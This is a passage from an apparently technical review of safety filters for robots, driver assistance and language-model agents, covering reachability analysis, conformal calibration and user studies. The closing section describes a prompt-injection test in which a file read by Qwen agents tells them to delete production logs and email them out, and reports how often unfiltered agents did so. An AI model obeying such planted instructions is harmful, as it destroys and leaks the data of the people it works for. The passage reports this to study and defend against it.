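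If the classifier rejects the same 4.67% of states in the direct test, the counts suggest that those states account for roughly three quarters of that test's failures. A little over a third of the rejected states would have ended in failure under the filter, and the rest would have been safe. Whether rejecting them makes the road safer depends on what takes over, because a driver who gets the wheel back just as somebody steps into the road may do worse than the filter.

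Raising the cut-off and using the classifier both reject some starts, but Hu found that at equal certified safety, the higher cut-off rejected a much larger share. In this sense, the trusted region makes the filter more permissive.

Hu suggests repeating the check during drives longer than 10 seconds. But the states a car reaches partway through an encounter are not a random sample of starting states, so the 99.21% figure may not apply to them.

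### One opponent

The guarantee covers one distribution of starting states and one adversary, a network trained to make the car fail, so it doesn't extend to every person who might step into the road. Hu argues that testing against a strong adversary is still useful because less aggressive people will typically cause no more failures.

This is plausible for ordinary pedestrians but not for every adversary. In the 2023 trials, the failure rate ranged from 0.5% against an ordinary walker to 36.4% against an adversary that could violate the inference hypothesis. The choice of opponent can matter far more than the increase from 97.34% to 99.21%. The opponent used in the certification may also be weaker than the exact worst case, as the learned adversary was in the race car tests.

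Pedestrians don't behave like this adversary. If they did, a failure rate of 0.79% per 10-second encounter would be far too high for real traffic. The certificate doesn't include a failure rate for how pedestrians actually behave. Measuring that rate would take test runs with real people or with a simulator that represents them well.

### When a new policy changes the people

Even with a perfect sample of pedestrians, the bound would hold only while future encounters resembled the tested ones. Hu assumes that the car's actions don't change the distribution of encounters but acknowledges that this may not hold when the filter strongly influences people.

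In the simulated tests, the adversary responds to the finished filter, so the count already includes its reactions. But if engineers later give the car a bolder route planner, pedestrians will respond differently, and the old runs will no longer represent their behavior. People can also change while the car stays the same, like the drivers who gradually learned to push past a car that was trying to slow them down.

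Calibration becomes circular when it changes how the robot moves. Suppose the robot with 19 recorded walks starts keeping an extra 80 centimetres from people's predicted positions. It takes wider paths, people react to them, and the largest prediction error might grow to 1.2 metres. If the robot widens its margin to match, people will react to that too. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

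They propose one of three repairs that appeared in 2025. All three use conformal prediction to set how far the robot stays from people's predicted positions, and none tracks a belief about what people want.

### Repair 1: add a margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let the robot improve its plan in rounds. In each round, it carries out its current plan many times, records how far people stray from their predicted paths, and finds the radius $q$ that covers the required share of them. Before it switches to a new plan, it increases this radius by the most that people could change their behaviour in response:

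$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the safety radii for the current plan and the next one. The number $\kappa$ combines how much the plan changes when the radius changes with how much people's paths change when the plan changes.

Suppose the robot starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres, finds that 0.8 metres would have been enough, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. It can't go straight to 0.8 metres, because people may behave differently when the robot is less cautious. The equation gives a new radius of 1.04 metres. If 0.8 metres is again enough in the next round, the radius shrinks to 0.85 metres.

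This repair protects people in every round and not just at the end, but it has demanding conditions:

- The robot must start with a radius that is already known to be safe.
- Small changes in the robot's movements must never cause sudden jumps in what people do, and somebody must know a bound on the size of the effect.
- The explicit update requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius settles down requires it to be below 1/3.

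The second condition is the hardest to meet on a street. When a pedestrian decides at the last moment, a tiny difference in a car's speed can change whether they cross before or after it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let designers estimate the sensitivity from data, but the guarantee requires a true bound.

The method was tested on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90% correct predictions. By design, the predictor did not account for the pedestrian moving away from the car. With the added margin for reactions, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 (the car had to keep a distance of 0.8 on the same scale), and the predictions met the target throughout. A version that recalibrated in each round but left out this margin had almost no correct predictions in the early rounds. Two versions that calibrated only once settled on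 a radius of about 0.54, and the pedestrian nearly always moved outside it.

These prediction failures were not necessarily collisions, since a pedestrian who backs away from the car also leaves the predicted region. In a second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, no method had any collisions. The other quadcopters had also learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the first one's plan did. In that test, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre with a $\kappa$ of 0.6, which is too high for the convergence proof to apply.

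### Repair 2: recalibrate until nothing changes

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) have the robot calibrate its margin, drive with it, collect new data and recalibrate until the margin stops changing. The guarantee then holds without an extra margin, because people react to the robot as they did in the data used to set its margin.

The process converges if each round shrinks the difference between any two possible patterns of behaviour. Binny and Dixit also smooth the updates by mixing each new margin with the previous one.

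There is no guarantee before convergence. In one version with two simulated cars, collision rates over successive rounds were 42.5%, 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5%. A company couldn't run those rounds on a public road, so it would have to recalibrate in a simulator.

The table compares a single calibration with the stronger version of the method, which also retrains the predictor in each round. Each test used 200 simulated runs. A miss is a prediction whose margin did not cover where a car went, and a success is a run in which the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

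| | Allowed misses | Actual misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two cars, recalibrated | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three cars, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three cars, recalibrated | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two cars, the calibration produced a margin so wide that the cars sometimes blocked each other and never reached their goals. The same calibration produced far too narrow a margin for three cars, all of which were now keeping one. Adding a bit of caution to every old calibration therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

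With three cars and no retraining, the margins appeared to settle after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue. They conclude that the settling point was unstable. The convergence condition probably didn't hold in that case, and a robot that stopped at round four could not have detected this.

### Repair 3: simulate the crowd before each move

Huang and colleagues run the loop in simulation while the robot is driving through a crowd. The robot first makes a plan that assumes its predictions are correct. It then simulates how the people around it would react to that plan, measures how wrong its predictions would be, and replans with a margin of that size. It repeats this up to ten times before it moves.

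The guarantee holds only if the loop converges and the planner can find a path that respects all the margins. Even then, it weakens quickly as the crowd grows, because it adds up the chances of error over every person and every time step:

$$P(\text{no collision}) \ge 1 - \alpha N T$$

Here $\alpha$ is the allowed error for one person at one step, $N$ is the number of people and $T$ is the number of steps. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.05 and $T$ was 5. For one person the lower bound is 75%, but for ten people it is −150%, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for ten people would need an $\alpha$ of 0.001 and much wider margins.

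Among ten simulated people, the new method's margins covered the true paths 93% of the time, compared with 85% for margins calibrated in advance on a crowd without a robot. Both are above the 75% that the method guarantees per person. The better coverage didn't reduce failures. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 trials with the new method and 99 of 100 with the old one.

The test also favoured the method because the same program, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm called ORCA, controlled the people in both the trials and the robot's simulations. Huang and colleagues think this is why one pass through the loop worked about as well as ten, and they expect to need more passes with real people. If the simulator mispredicts how people react, the calibration will be wrong too, and more passes won't correct it.

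Nobody has yet combined any of these repairs with the pedestrian filter, although Hu names the first two as promising ways to extend it. The first would need a bound on how strongly people react, and the second would need a simulator for the rounds before convergence. All three were tested only in simulation.

### Barrier functions and hidden positions

Two other papers from 2026 combine conformal prediction with safety filters for robots that can't observe everything. Both use barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach danger. In terms of the safety value function, the rule is

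$$\dot V \ge -\gamma V$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, $V$ can fall no faster than 2 per second when $V = 2$, and no faster than 0.1 per second when $V = 0.1$, so it can approach zero but never cross it. As in DualShield, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the rule.

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) describes a robot that gets noisy measurements of its own position and has to estimate its velocity. Jahanshahi and Chen recorded 500 runs in which they knew the true state, and took the largest estimation error from each. The 476th smallest of these errors was 0.0742, so by the $k/(n+1)$ rule, the error in a new run stays below that value with 95% probability. They enlarged the obstacles to allow for this error and solved the safety game on the estimated state. The problem stays four-dimensional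 because the uncertainty becomes a fixed margin instead of extra coordinates. In their example, a robot passes between two obstacles, and the 95% guarantee covers the full 5 seconds.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) keeps a full belief about the robot's location, made up of thousands of particles with more than 10,000 coordinates. Each particle is a possible location. The filter takes a barrier function for a robot whose location is known and applies it separately to every particle except a small share of the worst ones. It can run in real time because it never solves a game over the belief, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of particles. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the robot toward places where it can determine its location.

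The guarantee covers only the interval between two measurements, so risk accumulates over successive intervals. For a 95% chance of staying safe over 100 measurements, the risk in each interval can be only about 0.05%, which requires at least 1,950 particles. The guarantee also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, that some action always satisfies the constraints, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. Vahs and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method was safer and completed its tasks more often than existing planners. They also tested it on a space-robotics platform, where a robot that didn't know its starting position located itself by bumping into walls.

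In both papers, the hidden state is the robot's own position or velocity rather than a person's intention. This makes calibration easier in two ways. First, researchers can measure a robot's true position in a laboratory and compare it with the estimate, but no instrument records whether a stranger meant to cross the road. Second, unlike a pedestrian, a wall doesn't react to the robot. In Jahanshahi and Chen's example, the robot's control inputs cancel out of the estimation error, so the calibration data remain valid when the filter changes.

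## A racing assistant and a passing cyclist: harms other than collision

In the cases so far, the failure set has contained physical events, mostly collisions. But a filter that prevents a crash can still wrench control of the car away from the driver, and a car can badly frighten a cyclist without touching them. One study changes how the filter intervenes to protect the driver's sense of control, and another changes which states count as unsafe to protect the cyclist.

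### A filter between the driver and the car

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes a human-centered safety filter for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The driver races a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tries to overtake a slower Mazda. The failure set contains the states in which the BMW is off the track or touching another car.

The driver's steering and pedal inputs pass through the filter, which can change any of them before they reach the car. The Isaacs equation therefore needs no inner minimum over the person's actions:

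$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{a \in A}\ V\big(f(x,a)\big) \Big\}$$

The safe set is the same for a driver who wants to win and a driver who wants to hit the wall, because the filter can overrule both. The method therefore needs no model of the driver's intentions and uses only the current position of the wheel and pedals.

The equation also doesn't treat the other car, a Mazda, as an adversary. If it did, the filter could never allow the two cars to race side by side, since the Mazda might swerve at any moment. Oh and colleagues therefore treat the Mazda as part of the simulator, without the adversarial training used for the deceptive pedestrian, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee there will be no collisions.

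### The smallest sufficient change

The filter uses a function $Q(x,a)$, which gives the safety value of taking action $a$ now and defending the car as well as possible afterwards. (It is unrelated to the $Q$ in the noisily rational model.) The highest $Q$ over all actions is $V(x)$. If the driver's input is $h$, the filter solves

$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,a) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

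This is a step-by-step version of the barrier rule in the previous section, except that $\gamma$ is now the share of $V$ that must remain after each step. Oh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.7.

Suppose a driver approaches a hairpin bend with the throttle down, and $V$ is 1 metre. The driver's input has a $Q$ of 0.4, and the safest available action, hard braking, has a $Q$ of 1.0. The filter requires a $Q$ of at least 0.7. If $Q$ changes linearly between the two actions, the filter moves the input halfway toward hard braking. A switching filter would leave the input alone until $V$ reached zero, then take over completely.

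Even the gradual version would let $V$ fall from 1 metre to 3 centimetres in a third of a second, because the filter runs 30 times a second.

$Q$ takes the action as an input, so the filter doesn't need to predict the car's next state. This also let Oh and colleagues learn $Q$ by trial and error without knowing the simulator's physics. The input to $Q$ is 133 numbers, including recent speeds, tyre slip and distances to the edge of the track. Training took more than three weeks on one consumer graphics card, largely because the simulator runs only in real time.

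Because the learned $Q$ is only approximate, searching all actions for the smallest change gave poor safety in practice. The filter instead tries 2,000 blends of the driver's input and the learned fallback action, and picks the one closest to the driver's input that satisfies the constraint. A smaller change that also satisfies the constraint may exist outside these blends. For example, if the fallback brakes and steers, a driver who only needed to brake gets some unwanted steering too.

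### Eighty-three drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the filter on 83 people. They assigned 29 to the human-centered filter, 29 to a switching filter based on the same learned $Q$, and 25 to no filter, with similar average driving experience in each group. Everyone drove for five minutes unaided, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five minutes unaided again. In the middle session, all three groups knew only that they might receive AI assistance, which controlled for a placebo effect.

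The researchers counted collisions and departures from the track, and measured how much each filter changed the driver's input. They measured smoothness by jerk (how abruptly the car's acceleration changes) and jumps in the controls. After each session, participants rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race."

| Measure in the assisted session | Human-centered filter against no filter | Human-centered filter against switching filter |
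|---|---|---|
| Departures from the track | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Smoothness, measured and felt | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The human-centered filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the input was 40% smaller (0.184 versus 0.305). If those averages include the time when the filters did nothing, as the paper's plots do, a typical intervention measured about 0.6 for the human-centered filter and 1.5 for the switching filter, on a scale where moving one control across its full range would measure 2. Drivers apparently preferred frequent small corrections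 to less frequent large ones.

Oh and colleagues report significance levels but no standardised effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how much the ratings differed. They conclude that the filter doesn't compromise agency compared with having no filter because they found no significant difference between the two, but the unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control. With groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

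The questionnaire was more reliable on some subjects than others. It had a positive and a negative statement for each subject, so someone who agreed with one should have disagreed with the other. Answers were acceptably consistent for control (a consistency score of 0.72), but hardly at all for the assistant's predictability (0.18).

In the final session, both groups that had used a filter drove slower laps than before, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences weren't significant, but Oh and colleagues see a possible sign of over-reliance. If the effect is real, a filter that feels good to use could leave drivers less able to control the car without it.

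### Measuring agency while it is being lost

The constraint in this filter protects only the car's physical margin. The driver's agency is represented only in the quantity being minimised, so the filter will override the driver as much as the constraint requires, with no limit on how often. The choice of $\gamma$ also trades agency against comfort. In tests with an automated driver, higher values made the ride smoother but changed more of the input. Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, and the same value later did best on a score that weighted input change and smoothness equally.

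The size of the change may also be a poor measure of how much control people feel they have. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people grasped objects with a robot arm that blended their joystick commands with its own. The arm moved only when they pushed the joystick, and for most of the way they set its speed and the robot changed only its direction. Even so, people's sense of agency weakened when the robot had more control, although performance improved.

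Collier and colleagues suggest tracking the angle between the commanded and actual directions during use, as a proxy for one component of agency. They know of no method that estimates the sense of agency itself in real time. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, rely on participants' reports, as Oh and colleagues do. People who operated a robot through virtual reality reported feeling safer and less interfered with when a barrier filter corrected the blended commands, but the filter received no information about those feelings.

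### A cyclist who might feel threatened

Noronha and Oh (2026), in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, try to include the cyclist's reaction in the safety computation. (This is Jean Oh, a different researcher, and the manuscript dates from 2020.) An automated car has to overtake a cyclist, and three coordinates describe the situation: the distance between them along the road, its rate of change, and the sideways distance. The failure set is a circle of radius 1 metre.

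In the ordinary version of this game, the cyclist's only input is acceleration. Noronha and Oh replace it with a "reaction" that also depends on where the car is and how fast it is moving:

1. They compute $V$ for the ordinary game and label each state safe or dangerous according to its sign.
2. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the safe states only.
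3. They give the network both kinds of state. It reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so they treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of danger.
4. They feed this classification back into the reachability computation as the cyclist's response to the car.

The states come from the Safety Pilot Michigan Database, which covers 34 million miles of driving around Ann Arbor. A search found about 40,500 encounters with cyclists. The researchers then removed false detections, very brief or distant encounters, and cyclists on the right side of the road, where cyclists in Michigan normally ride. The remaining data were not enough to train the classifier, so they added synthetic states with altered times to collision and cyclist accelerations.

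The new computation also marks states as unsafe when the car is about 2 metres from the cyclist but more than 2 metres per second slower. Noronha and Oh accept that these states aren't physically dangerous in theory, but argue that a cyclist would feel threatened by a car that close. They conclude that their method reflects human perception.

The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. The labels come from a value function about collisions, and no cyclist reported feeling anything, so the network had no information about fear to learn from. The explanation also conflicts with the theory. Noronha and Oh describe the modified set of cyclist actions as typically a subset of the original, and a smaller control bound can only enlarge the safe set, so it can't create a new unsafe region. Some other difference between the two computations must be responsible, and the paper doesn't identify it.

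Noronha and Oh tested the method on 60 recorded encounters, comparing it with the human drivers and with a similar learned planner that lacked the cyclist's reaction:

| | Time in potentially unsafe states | Total time for 60 encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39.0% | 253 s | 0 |
| Planner without the reaction | 36.8% | 199 s | 0 |
| Planner with the reaction | 31.6% | 233 s | 0 |

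The planner with the reaction spent less time in unsafe states but took 17% longer than the planner without it. It still spent almost a third of its time in states that count as unsafe under the analysis, because $V$ is only part of the reward that the planner learns to maximise. The planner can accept a low $V$ to reach its goal sooner, so the method no longer guarantees even physical safety.

### What cyclists report

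There are data on how cyclists feel when drivers overtake them. In *Drivers' and cyclists' safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 overtakes on rural roads in Spain. Eight cyclists, all men, rated the risk of each overtake as it happened by pressing one of five coloured buttons on the handlebars.

Perceived risk rose when cars passed closer or faster. In the fitted model, half a metre less clearance multiplied the odds of a higher risk rating by about 7, and an extra 5 metres per second multiplied them by about 3. A cyclist one standard deviation more anxious than average rated cars roughly as an average cyclist would if they passed 70 centimetres closer. Some of the differences between cyclists may reflect traffic, since the eight men didn't all meet the same cars.

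These results can't confirm the extra region that Noronha and Oh found, because every car in the Spanish data was overtaking and none was moving more slowly than the cyclist beside it. But they suggest that clearance, speed and one personal constant could capture much of what a cyclist perceives as danger.

### Perceived danger as a constraint

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, propose a formula of this kind for mobile robots. For a person and robot approaching each other, it is

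$$I = \left[\frac{d - \big(D_{\min} + v^2/2A\big)}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}$$

with the result limited to between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). Here $d$ is the distance, $v$ the closing speed and $A$ the robot's maximum braking. $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ can be 0.46 and 3.7 metres, and $\rho$ is the personal constant.

A designer could put this into a safety game by defining failure as, for instance, $I$ below 0.5. The physical coordinates would stay the same, and $\rho$ would become a hidden state. At zero speed, a person with a $\rho$ of 0.29 would need 0.76 metres of space, and one with a $\rho$ of 2.87 would need 3 metres. Both values come from the study, in which 61 people either watched a rescue robot or waited for it to carry them. Their scores fell into four or five groups for each role, so a belief over a few types might be enough.

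The index would first have to track what people feel. Among people the robot carried, the index fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between the first and second trials, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as declining perceived safety. But the same people's average safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, so a guarantee on the index would have treated an increase in how safe they felt as a decrease.

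The robot would also need a way to update its belief about $\rho$ during an encounter. Pandey and colleagues fitted $\rho$ afterwards from questionnaires, which a passing car can't use. The car would have to learn which of the cyclist's behaviours indicate discomfort, such as moving toward the kerb.

A statistical guarantee would then require ratings from many more people. Under the conformal rule in the previous section, ratings from eight cyclists can support a bound that holds for a ninth with probability at most 8/9, or 89%, and only if the ninth resembles them. Ratings from eight young men are weak evidence about a child or a nervous beginner. The car would also need a fallback that keeps the cyclist comfortable, and on a narrow road, passing and following closely may both make the cyclist uncomfortable.

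### Agency as a constraint

Limiting how much control the driver loses to the filter is harder, because the limit can conflict with preventing a crash. Suppose the racing filter had a limit on how much it could change the driver's input over a lap. The total change so far would become another coordinate of the state, and exceeding the limit would count as a failure. A driver who kept steering toward the wall would force the filter either to exceed the limit or to let the car crash. No state would be safe against every possible driver, so the analysis would have to exclude some driver inputs, which would require the driver model that Oh and colleagues were able to avoid.

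Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, guarantee limits on a human quantity, a pilot's workload. They define workload as the square of the control input plus the square of its rate of change. An equation predicts how the pilot responds to errors in the aircraft's pitch. Their program simulates the same pilot flying without assistance and keeps the assisted pilot's workload within a band around the simulated pilot's. Uzun and Yildiz prove that the workload never leaves the band, because the program can always satisfy the constraints by switching the assistance off.

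The baseline matters because an earlier version of the method derived its limits from the assisted flight. When faulty assistance changed the pilot's workload, the limits changed too. The same could happen to any measure of agency that treats a driver's behaviour as normal after the filter has influenced it.

In F-16 simulations, the new filter kept four kinds of fault under control. It also restricted good assistance, which reduced tracking error by 13% with the filter and 30% without it. The joint state has 12 coordinates, but the proof doesn't need a grid because the model is linear. The proof covers a modelled pilot's stick movements, and no real pilot took part.

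The proof also depends on switching off the assistance as a fallback. That satisfies the constraint on the pilot's workload, but a racing filter can't do it because the driver at the hairpin would go off the track. A filter that had to satisfy a workload constraint and keep the car on the track would need to put one constraint first, or prove that the driver never reaches a state where they conflict.

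Another way to define agency is as *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can determine future states. If steering left or right reliably takes a car to two different places, the driver has one bit of empowerment. If a filter sends the car to the same place either way, the driver has none. A designer could compute this from a model of the car and the filter, without a questionnaire. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related measure of human power for whole populations, but as an objective for AI agents rather than a hard limit. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's empowerment, so it matters whose empowerment the designer includes.

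## Language-model agents: safe sets over conversations and tool use

A chatbot affects the world mostly through what its user does next, so its safety depends on how the user responds as well as on what it writes. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac propose treating an AI system and its user as one feedback loop and computing a safe set for the pair.

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot answers "take a bowl", a check on the text would find nothing harmful, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter would account for what the child might do next and change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

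### The user's mind as part of the state

The state of this game has three parts:

$$(s,\ z^{\mathrm{AI}},\ z^{\mathrm{H}})$$

- $s$ is the state of the world, such as which bowl is in the microwave.
- $z^{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the AI's internal representation of the interaction, such as the numbers a language model computes from the conversation so far.
- $z^{\mathrm{H}}$ is the user's internal state, meaning their beliefs and intentions.

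All three can change with every exchange. The AI can't observe $z^{\mathrm{H}}$, so it is a hidden state, like a pedestrian's goal. In the Deception Game, the only belief in the state was the car's belief about the person. Here the state also contains the person's own beliefs, which the AI's words can change.

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs. The failure set contains every combination of $s$ and $z^{\mathrm{H}}$ that violates such a need. Their examples are physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm. A user's state of mind can therefore count as a failure even if nothing physical has happened.

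Since the AI can't check this directly, they add an inferred failure set, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that harm may have occurred. The safety value function is defined over these internal states:

$$V(z) = \max_{a}\ \min_{h \in \hat H(z)}\ \min\big\{\, g(z),\ \mathbb{E}_o\big[V(f(z,a,h,o))\big] \big\}$$

Here $z$ is short for $z^{\mathrm{AI}}$, $a$ is what the AI says or does, $h$ is the user's response and $\hat H$ is the control bound. $\mathbb{E}_o$ averages over what the AI might observe next. A dialogue filter would apply the switching rule from the first section to the chatbot's answers.

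Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter keeps the AI out of its inferred failure set if its monitor is accurate and the user stays within the control bound. This guarantee is weaker than keeping the user safe, because it still holds in one of their own examples, where a racist remark hurts a user without the AI detecting it.

The average in the equation weakens it further. If the next observation leads to a $V$ of 2 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 0.5 and the action counts as safe, although half the time the AI can no longer avoid a failure.

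The control bound also matters, because specifying a microwave-safe bowl helps only if the filter can assume that the child won't then take a metal one. The framework lets designers exclude from this bound harmful actions that people would take only by knowingly ignoring the danger.

Someone also has to specify which needs count. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources: designers' rules, common sense extracted from a language model, direct feedback from the user, and the AI's inferences from the user's behaviour. As early evidence for the second source, they showed that GPT-4 could recognise a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. They did not build a filter, and they warn that others could manipulate people by misusing a system that accounts for their responses when it plans.

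### Training a guardrail on consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind for language models that take actions as well as produce text. Most existing guardrails for these agents classify text as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe part. If the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle, blocking its output can cause a crash.

The filter, ReGuard, is Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car past obstacles by reading a description of the scene and answering a multiple-choice question about which way to turn. The car's true state has three coordinates (two for position and one for heading), but ReGuard receives only the text, which it represents with about 379,000 numbers (370 × 1,024).

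After each action, the simulator returns the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which serves as the margin $g$. ReGuard learns the safety value of each action from these margins, so nobody has to label any text as harmful. It learns as in ISAACS but without an adversary, and the learned values provide both the monitor and the fallback.

The table shows how often the car reached its goal or failed when each policy steered it continuously:

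| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same approach, but trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter with access to the true state and much better than far larger models. But the larger models weren't trained for the task, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so the comparison doesn't show what a current model could do.

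ReGuard's monitor approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but it also made a dangerous kind of error by approving 44% of those from which the fallback could not. The race car's learned filter mostly erred by being too cautious.

To compare ReGuard with flag-and-block guardrails, Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail model, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Whenever it predicted a failure, it stopped the run. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at that point, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The agents it guarded reached their goals no more often than unguarded ones.

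Giving this monitor a recovery policy made little difference, even when that policy drove well on its own. The monitor checks only one step ahead, so it often gives a warning when a crash is already unavoidable, as it was for the car 8 metres from the pedestrian. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three language models it guarded, without retraining for any of them.

In the second test, the agent had to bring a cart on a simulated shopping site below a $50 budget before checkout. The margin was the budget minus the cart total. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model on which ReGuard is based succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is too small to show that the training helped.

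### Advice that has to sound urgent

In the third test, the AI gives advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of the driver has no special instructions, and the other listens only to advice that seems particularly urgent. ReGuard receives the correct steering action and only has to put it into words.

Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard advise the driver when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. This reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% for the ordinary driver and from 67.8% to 57.1% for the driver who needed convincing. With the second driver, ReGuard emphasised the danger and put the suggested action in capital letters.

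Here the AI has to change someone's beliefs to prevent a crash. But as with SLIDE, the failure set contains only physical events, so an exaggerated warning would count as safe if it made the driver turn.

The method also needs a simulator that can detect whether an action led to harm. Harm is easy to detect when it depends on a collision or a shopping cart total, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other uses of agents lack such a simulator.

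### A risk budget for tool calls

Software agents can cause irreversible harm, such as deleting a database. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability of such harm during a task. Their method needs only logs of what happened when agents previously used the same tools, not a simulator.

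The method replaces the agent's whole transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. The file-system test uses four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. Each of the 16 possible combinations is a state. The actions are types of tool call, such as reading or deleting a file, and one action halts the agent and hands control to a human.

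The logs show how often each call led from one state to another. Since the true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, the method considers every set of probabilities $C(s,a)$ that is compatible with the logs at a chosen confidence level. It then computes the worst-case risk:

$$R_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, R_{k-1}(s')$$

$R_k(s)$ is the highest possible probability of irreversible harm within the next $k$ calls. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. $D(s)$ is the set of calls that the filter permits in state $s$.

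The inner maximum uses the worst probabilities consistent with the logs, and the outer maximum uses the most dangerous permitted call, so the calculation treats the language model as an adversary. The limit therefore holds for any model behind the filter, and an operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

Suppose a call with two possible outcomes appears 4,000 times in the logs and goes wrong 12% of the time. With 96 combinations of state and call to cover at 95% confidence, the method allows for the call going wrong about 15% of the time. If a call never appears in the logs, the method assumes it always has the worst outcome on a list supplied by engineers.

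The designer sets a *risk budget*, such as a 5% chance of harm per task. The program starts by permitting everything and forbids one call at a time until the worst-case risk from the starting state is within the budget. A filter that permits only halting always stays within the budget, so a solution always exists, though it may be useless.

Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. With a risk budget of 10%, one filter had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They repeated the test with 200 independent sets of logs, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget.

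### Three open-weight models in a file system

The logs for the file-system test came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. In this test, an agent can cause harm by changing file permissions in the production directory without confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out.

The filter blocked both routes by forbidding only 4% of the combinations of state and call. A simpler filter that used frequencies in the logs as the true probabilities forbade nothing and certified a risk of zero, because the dangerous calls never appeared in the logs. With this simpler filter in place, an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

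Baheri and Wei then put three open-weight Qwen2.5 models behind the filter, without refitting it. Each model ran 150 times per setting. In 39 of these runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. These are the results at the least random setting:

| Model size | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
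|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter allowed no harm in any of the 1,050 runs, which included runs with the scripted agent and with a more random setting for each model. This result is compatible with an average harm rate of up to 0.29%. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the filter because it tended to skip the confirmation step, then performed it when the filter blocked its next call.

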